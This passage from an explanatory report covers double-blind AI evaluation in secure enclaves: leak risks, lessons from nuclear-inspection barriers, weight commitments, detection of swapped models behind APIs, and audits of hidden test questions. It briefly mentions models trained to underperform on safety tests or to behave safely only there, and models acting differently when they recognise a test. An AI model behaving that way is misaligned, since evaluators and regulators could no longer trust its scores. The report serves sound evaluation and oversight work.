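But the attacker needs to break only one of them to steal the secrets, so the chance of a leak is

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%,

nearly twice the original 5%. That is a bad trade when the main purpose is secrecy. Rerunning only a small sample of questions on the second technology would expose fewer questions, but it would still expose all the weights. Splitting the secrets between hosts with secure multi-party computation would avoid the problem, but it is far too slow for a frontier model.

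Independent verifiers are a better use of extra parties, because they see only the attestation and so can't leak the questions or weights. If three organisations must approve the attestation before either side sends its secrets, it will be wrongly approved only if all three lie or make a mistake. Verifiers can't detect a report signed with a stolen key, so they should also check that the report comes from an approved machine. Letting the evaluator itself verify the hardware report seems the cheapest and most useful of these changes for the next pilot. Trask and colleagues say future work will revisit Google's role in verification.

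### What nuclear inspections can teach

Arms control has a similar problem. An inspector may want to confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead, but detailed radiation measurements could reveal the warhead's design. An information barrier puts the detector and a small computer inside a closed box that shows only a green or red light. The host country must be sure the box doesn't leak the measurements, and the inspector must be sure the host hasn't rigged it to show green. The UK and Norway began working on a joint prototype in the late 2000s.

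Designing the box together is the easiest remedy to copy, since a reproducible build lets both sides check the enclave's software. An evaluation can also release only a grade or a score, just as the box releases only a green or red light.

Random selection carries over in part. In an inspection, the host can supply several identical boxes, and the inspector chooses one to use and others to take apart. An evaluator could likewise choose among ten servers. If the host has tampered with five and the evaluator opens only one besides the server it uses, the chance of using a tampered server while opening a clean one is

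5/10 × 5/9 ≈ 28%.

If the evaluator opens five, the host's best chance falls to 10%, which it gets by tampering with only one server. Inspectors can spot an interposer this way, but not a change inside a chip with billions of transistors. Designers of information barriers can avoid that problem by using very simple electronics, but a frontier model can't run on such hardware. Researchers at Princeton built a barrier around a 1970s processor, partly because nobody could have sabotaged it decades ago with warhead inspections in mind.

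Inspectors also use seals, cameras and joint custody to stop either side from being alone with the equipment. An evaluation could do the same by running on a disconnected server in a locked room, with staff from both sides present and any storage destroyed afterwards. That would make it very hard to install an interposer unnoticed or to send the questions out over a network. But it would be slow and expensive, so it probably makes sense only for the most sensitive tests.

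### Are enclaves strong enough for frontier weights?

A developer has good reason to doubt that an enclave will protect its weights. Training a frontier model costs tens of millions of dollars or more, while the parts for the DDRop attack cost $159. Enclave manufacturers don't promise protection against physical attacks, and states that might want the weights have the money and skill to carry them out. ANSSI notes that researchers have regularly got around enclave protections in the ten years since enclaves appeared, so a system that is secure today may not stay secure for the life of a model.

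The best reply is that an enclave adds to a contract and doesn't replace it. Enclaves are good at preventing the accidental leaks that contracts handle worst. An enclave also makes deliberate theft harder to excuse. A company that finds test questions in its logs can call it a mistake, but it would struggle to explain an interposer in one of its servers. In terms of the earlier deterrence formula, if C is the cost of breaking the enclave, a breach is unattractive when

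q × L + C > G,

where q is the chance of getting caught, L the resulting loss and G the gain. The parts are cheap, but C also includes finding people with the right skills who are willing to take part, and each of them could later talk, which raises q.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on where the weights would otherwise be. If the developer hosts the test, the weights stay on its own machines and the enclave only adds protection for the questions. Even with the weaknesses of the Gemini pilot, this is clearly better than an ordinary API. If an evaluator or another company hosts the test, the developer sends its weights somewhere they wouldn't otherwise go, and the enclave may be the main barrier to the host copying them. That may be an acceptable risk for an older model. For a frontier model, today's enclaves are too weak to rely on without a physically guarded site, a short list of approved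 machines and a contract that makes the host pay for a leak.

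## Whether the right model took a sound test

Even if the enclave works perfectly and neither secret leaks, the evaluator has tested weights it can't see, and everyone else has to accept a score on questions they can't read. This secrecy makes it harder to notice if a developer submits a different model from the one it sells, or if an evaluator writes a bad test.

### Committing to the weights

Before the test, the developer can publish a hash of the weights, which commits the developer to them without revealing them. The enclave then hashes the weights it receives and runs the test only if the two hashes match. The developer can't later claim to have submitted another version, and a regulator with access to the developer's servers can check whether they hold the same file.

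Until somebody makes that check, the commitment shows only which file took the test, and customers could be using a different one. The developer could close this gap by also serving customers from enclaves, with the signed record that links a model to its audit. Zero-knowledge proofs could also show that individual answers came from the committed weights, but they are too slow for a frontier model.

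*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building verification into AI hardware, suggests proving that particular automated tests ran at regular intervals during training. This would give a regulator a history of the model but would not show which version customers use.

A hash also can't show whether a model has changed slightly or completely.

### Comparing sealed answers with the public service

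An evaluator without access to the developer's servers can compare behaviour instead. It sends the same prompts to the sealed model and the public service, then checks whether the answers seem to come from the same model. The prompts must not come from the hidden test, because sending those questions to the public service would reveal them to the developer. They should also look like ordinary customers' requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a dishonest provider could recognise well-known benchmark questions, answer those with the genuine model, and use a cheaper model for everything else.

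Evaluators can't expect a model to give identical answers when it runs on different systems. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services running public models and to their own copies of those models, with random sampling turned off. The answers never matched exactly, probably because of small differences in hardware and software, so evaluators need statistical tests to compare them.

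Most research on such tests concerns companies that sell access to other people's models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. It checked eight models on each service, and in 11 of the 24 cases the answers looked more like those of another model than those of the one advertised. One service's GPT-4o-mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small public model. Qwen scores 42.9% on GPQA, a difficult science test, and the real GPT-4o-mini scores 44.6%, so a customer could easily miss such a swap. The gap is much larger on competition mathematics, 3.3% against 14.4%.

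These results are weak evidence about developers that serve their own models, because those developers have more to lose than an anonymous reseller. The results are more useful for judging how well detection works. Zhang and colleagues also set up six services, three honest and three dishonest, to measure the error rates of two detection methods.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, take on a harder problem, a provider that replaces only some of the answers. The auditor collects replies to 200 ordinary prompts and runs each one through its own copy of the claimed model. For each token t, it calculates how surprising the token is to that model (s_t), how surprising a token the model would produce there on average (H_t), and the variance of that surprise (σ_t²). The score for a whole reply is

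z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²).

An honest provider's settings, such as a higher temperature, shift the scores of all the replies together. The auditor therefore adjusts the temperature in its own calculation until the scores average roughly zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3 and flags the provider if the count exceeds a limit, which was between 5 and 8 out of 200 replies in the experiments. A provider that takes a tenth of its replies from another model substitutes about 20 of the 200.

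| Method | What the auditor needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, tested by Cai and colleagues | Sample answers from both versions | About 50% accuracy at telling a model from its 8-bit version, the same as guessing |
| Model equality testing, tested by Cai and colleagues | Answers from the genuine model | With 20% of answers from an 8-bit version, no better than chance |
| Model equality testing, tested by Zhang and colleagues | Answers from the official service | Missed 18.7% of substitutions, with 4.7% false alarms |
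| Fingerprinting, tested by Zhang and colleagues | A database of known models' answers | Missed 5% of substitutions, with 3% false alarms |
| API-TAIL, tested by Mei and colleagues | The claimed model's weights | With 10% of answers replaced, caught at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 settings, with at most 6.9% false alarms |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues' dishonest services replaced every answer, while Mei and colleagues' replaced only one in ten.

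API-TAIL performed worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. It caught 33% to 42% of these cases on short answers and practically none on long answers from the developer's own platform. Evaluators have most reason to worry about this substitution, since a developer could easily test one version and sell a closely related one. The two versions may write almost identical text on everyday prompts but differ on dangerous ones.

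An evaluator of a proprietary model doesn't have the weights that API-TAIL needs, but the enclave does. The evaluator could collect 200 replies from the public service, encrypt them and send them in. An approved program would score them with the sealed weights and release only the count. Mei and colleagues' audits cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU, so the expense would be small. However, many current models write out reasoning that the public service doesn't return, and the program can't properly score an answer without it. The evaluator would probably have to compare the public and sealed models with reasoning turned off, if the service allows that.

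Trask and colleagues do not describe any comparison between the sealed Gemini model and the public one, so AVERI's findings apply to whatever weights Google sent into the enclave. Google had little obvious reason to send the wrong weights for a pilot with no published score, but a company might have a reason if its product launch depended on the result.

### Why an honest developer's product still differs

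A typical product adds to the model's weights a system prompt (standing instructions that the customer doesn't see), filters that block some requests or answers, and settings such as how long the model may reason. Any of these can change a score, and they make it harder to detect when a provider has swapped the model. One provider in Mei and colleagues' study openly added its own system prompt. API-TAIL flagged that provider in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, although nothing suggests that the provider had swapped the model.

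Compression affects some models and tests more than others, so an evaluator can't assume that a compressed model that closely matches the original on one test will do so on another. Cai and colleagues found that storing Llama-3-70B in 8 bits per weight lowered its MMLU score only from 78.2% to 77.8%. For the smaller Llama-3-8B, the average score on MATH fell from 20.4% to 15.2%. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, the 4-bit model in the enclave gave toxic answers about as often as the 16-bit model outside it (2.4% against 2.6%), but its summaries were noticeably less similar to the reference summaries.

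A correct fingerprint doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fingerprint matched on all three shadow APIs, but its accuracy there on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was about 37%, compared with 83.8% on Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause.

The evaluator can catch large differences cheaply by first running a public benchmark in the enclave and comparing the result with the developer's published score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends a similar check for models that a faulty set-up has degraded. Contamination matters less here, because the same model should recall the same answers in both places. On 1,000 questions with a score of about 80%, the standard error of the difference is roughly

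√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 1000) ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points. The check would reveal the collapse on MedQA at once but miss most of the effects of 8-bit compression.

What should go in the enclave depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. If the question is whether a model can explain how to make a weapon, the evaluator should test it without filters, since a thief or a clever user might get around them. Testing what customers will encounter requires the whole product, including the filters, which may be separate models that also have to be kept secret. Trask and colleagues mention neither product filters nor a system prompt, so it isn't clear how closely the pilot matched what Google's customers use.

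Updates are a simpler but persistent problem, because a score applies to only one version and a developer may release the next before the evaluator has finished its report. The parties could agree in advance which changes require a new test. If only the system prompt changes, the evaluator might just need to send a few hundred spare prompts to the public service, but new weights should probably require another sealed run.

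### Checking questions that outsiders can't read

Hidden tests contain mistakes too. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems in the hardest part of FrontierMath. No model had answered the prompts in AVERI's Gemini test before, so nobody had been able to use models' answers to find faulty prompts.

Rajore and colleagues propose letting an auditor inspect a random sample. If a share g of the questions is good, the chance that k random checks all find good ones is about g^k. Suppose 95% or fewer of the institute's 1,000 questions are good. The chance that 100 checks all pass is then at most about

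0.95^100 ≈ 0.006.

If all 100 sampled questions pass, the auditor can be fairly confident that more than 95% of the test is good. If 5% of a 1,000-question test were bad, the chance of all 100 passing would be about 0.0045, slightly lower than if the auditor could draw the same question more than once.

The method is good at catching carelessly made tests. At FrontierMath's error rate, 10 checks would have had a 99.6% chance of including a faulty problem. The method is much less sensitive to rare faults, since a test with 1% bad questions would pass 100 checks about 37% of the time. It also depends on the auditor recognising faults, which is hard with research-level mathematics. If the auditor notices only half of the faulty questions, 100 clean checks are evidence of an error rate below 10% rather than 5%.

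An honest evaluator can simply hand over the questions that the auditor picks. A dishonest one could write good questions to order once it knew which numbers the auditor had picked, or show the auditor one test and run another. Commitments prevent both. With an enclave, the procedure could go as follows:

1. For each question x_i and label l_i, the evaluator picks a random number r_i and publishes the commitment C_i = H(r_i ‖ x_i ‖ l_i).
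2. The auditor picks 100 question numbers at random.
3. The evaluator hands over those questions, labels and random numbers. The auditor checks that they produce the published commitments, then judges the questions.
4. When the test runs, the enclave recalculates all 1,000 commitments from the data it receives and stops if any of them differs.

The random numbers stop outsiders from guessing a question and confirming the guess by hashing it. Step 4 ensures that the model takes the audited test and prevents the evaluator from changing a label in the answer key after seeing the model's answers. Rajore and colleagues note that without an enclave, the evaluator would need a zero-knowledge proof for this step.

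An audit of single questions can still miss problems with the test as a whole. Each of the institute's questions might be fine, but if 900 of them were about phishing emails, the test would measure hacking skill poorly. Rajore and colleagues also describe audits that run a program over the whole test and reveal only its output. Such a program could count near-duplicates or the number of questions on each topic. It could also run several strong models and count the questions where they all give the same answer but the official answer is different, since many of those official answers are probably wrong.

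The random audit makes the test less secret, because the auditor has now read a tenth of it. The evaluator could leave those 100 questions out of the final score, but the result would be slightly less precise.

### Whether the test measures what it claims

A thousand flawless questions about cyberattacks may still be a poor guide to whether a model would help a real attacker. How well a test measures what it is supposed to measure is called construct validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

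Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that borrows questions from a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will do with awkward ones. Format requirements cause a different problem. In Schnabl and colleagues' enclave, the model scored 51.4% on MMLU, or 57.4% excluding answers the grading program couldn't read. The lower score therefore partly measures how well the model followed formatting instructions.

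The review's experts agreed only moderately when two of them assessed the same paper, and the review didn't cover benchmarks that companies or governments released without a conference paper. Hidden tests may be better than the average conference benchmark, since professional evaluators write some of them, but they also get less criticism from outsiders, so it isn't safe to assume they are better.

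Much of this criticism doesn't require seeing the questions, though. Bean and colleagues' experts assessed the published papers, and the maker of a hidden test could publish most of the same information, including a definition of what the test measures, the method for choosing questions, the number of questions, and the kinds of mistakes models make. Bean and colleagues supply a checklist for this purpose. The drawback is that any public description of a test helps developers tune their models.

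### Which tests suit a sealed box

Enclaves work best for tests with fixed prompts and answers that a program can check. Both sides can approve the code in advance, nothing needs to go in or out during the run, and only a score has to leave afterward. A large share of existing tests could work this way. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of the grading. But the reviewed papers date from 2024 or earlier, and more recent evaluations are often quite different.

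Even fixed prompts usually need adjustment, because a badly worded instruction can make a capable model look weak. The International Network advises evaluators to tune prompts on separate questions and suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final test. That would leave the institute with 200 to 300 scored questions and, at 70% accuracy, raise the standard error from 1.45 percentage points to between 2.6 and 3.2. Tuning also involves reading answers and trying again, so it requires either several rounds of approval or a looser agreement about what may leave the enclave.

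Other kinds of evaluation fit less well:

- **Agents.** An agent that only needs files and a command line can work inside the enclave. One that needs the internet can't do so safely, because its searches could leak the questions. The evaluator can supply saved copies of web pages or simulated websites instead. But the result then depends on how realistic the simulation is, and outsiders can't inspect that either.
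- **Human red-teaming.** Testers who try to provoke harmful behaviour choose each message in response to the last answer. An enclave can carry an encrypted conversation, but the developer can't approve the prompts beforehand, and the testers have to see everything the model writes. The developer would have to rely on limits on volume and on the testers' contracts.
- **Fine-tuning.** Some evaluators want to train a model further, for example to see how easily someone could remove its safeguards. Training takes far more memory than answering questions and produces new weights that no longer match the commitment. The enclave would have to record how it made them and then destroy them.
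- **Grading by another company's model.** Sending answers to a commercial grader reveals them to its owner, often along with the questions. If the grader's owner puts its weights in the enclave as well, there are three secrets to protect and a third party to satisfy. A public model is easier to arrange, but the evaluator should compare its grades with human ones on a sample of answers.

Isaac and colleagues expect double-blind evaluation to matter most for highly sensitive tests, such as those for cybersecurity or those run by government bodies. Many of these also test agents, so the tests that most need secrecy may often be the hardest to seal. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and hiding the questions beforehand does not prevent this.

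### Public tests, hidden tests and compromises between them

Public benchmarks are valuable because anyone can find a wrong answer, rerun the test or dispute what it measures, and a small university group can use one without negotiating with anybody. Rajore and colleagues acknowledge that private tests make access harder. Public questions also let other groups study exactly where models go wrong. Bean and colleagues mention work that sorted models' errors on GSM8K into types, which helped guide later improvements.

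The case for hidden tests is strongest when someone will act on the score, because nobody can reliably rule out that a model scored well on public questions by memorizing them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* adds that a developer who knows a safety test could train its model to underperform on those tasks, or to behave safely only on them. Some questions are also too dangerous to publish. A public benchmark therefore seems better for research and for finding flaws in the test, while a hidden one is better for deciding whether to release a model.

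Publishing retired questions gets some of both advantages. Outsiders can look for errors, and if the evaluator committed to the questions beforehand, they can confirm that these were part of the test. The questions have to be chosen at random, because an evaluator would naturally publish its best ones. If the institute published 100 of its 1,000 questions after a public draw, anyone could carry out the audit described above, and more readers would probably catch more mistakes. But someone has to write replacements, and outsiders may find an error only after a company or regulator has acted on the score. This approach also can't work for questions about building weapons.

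For those, independent reviewers are the best available substitute. A few specialists could read the whole test under a confidentiality agreement and judge its balance and difficulty, which are harder to judge from a random sample. They should have no ties to the developers whose models will take the test, and such people may be hard to find in a narrow field. Each reviewer could also leak the questions, and the public has to take the reviewers' word for the test's quality. An evaluator could reduce this reliance on trust by publishing the reviewers' names and criticisms, with any dangerous details removed.
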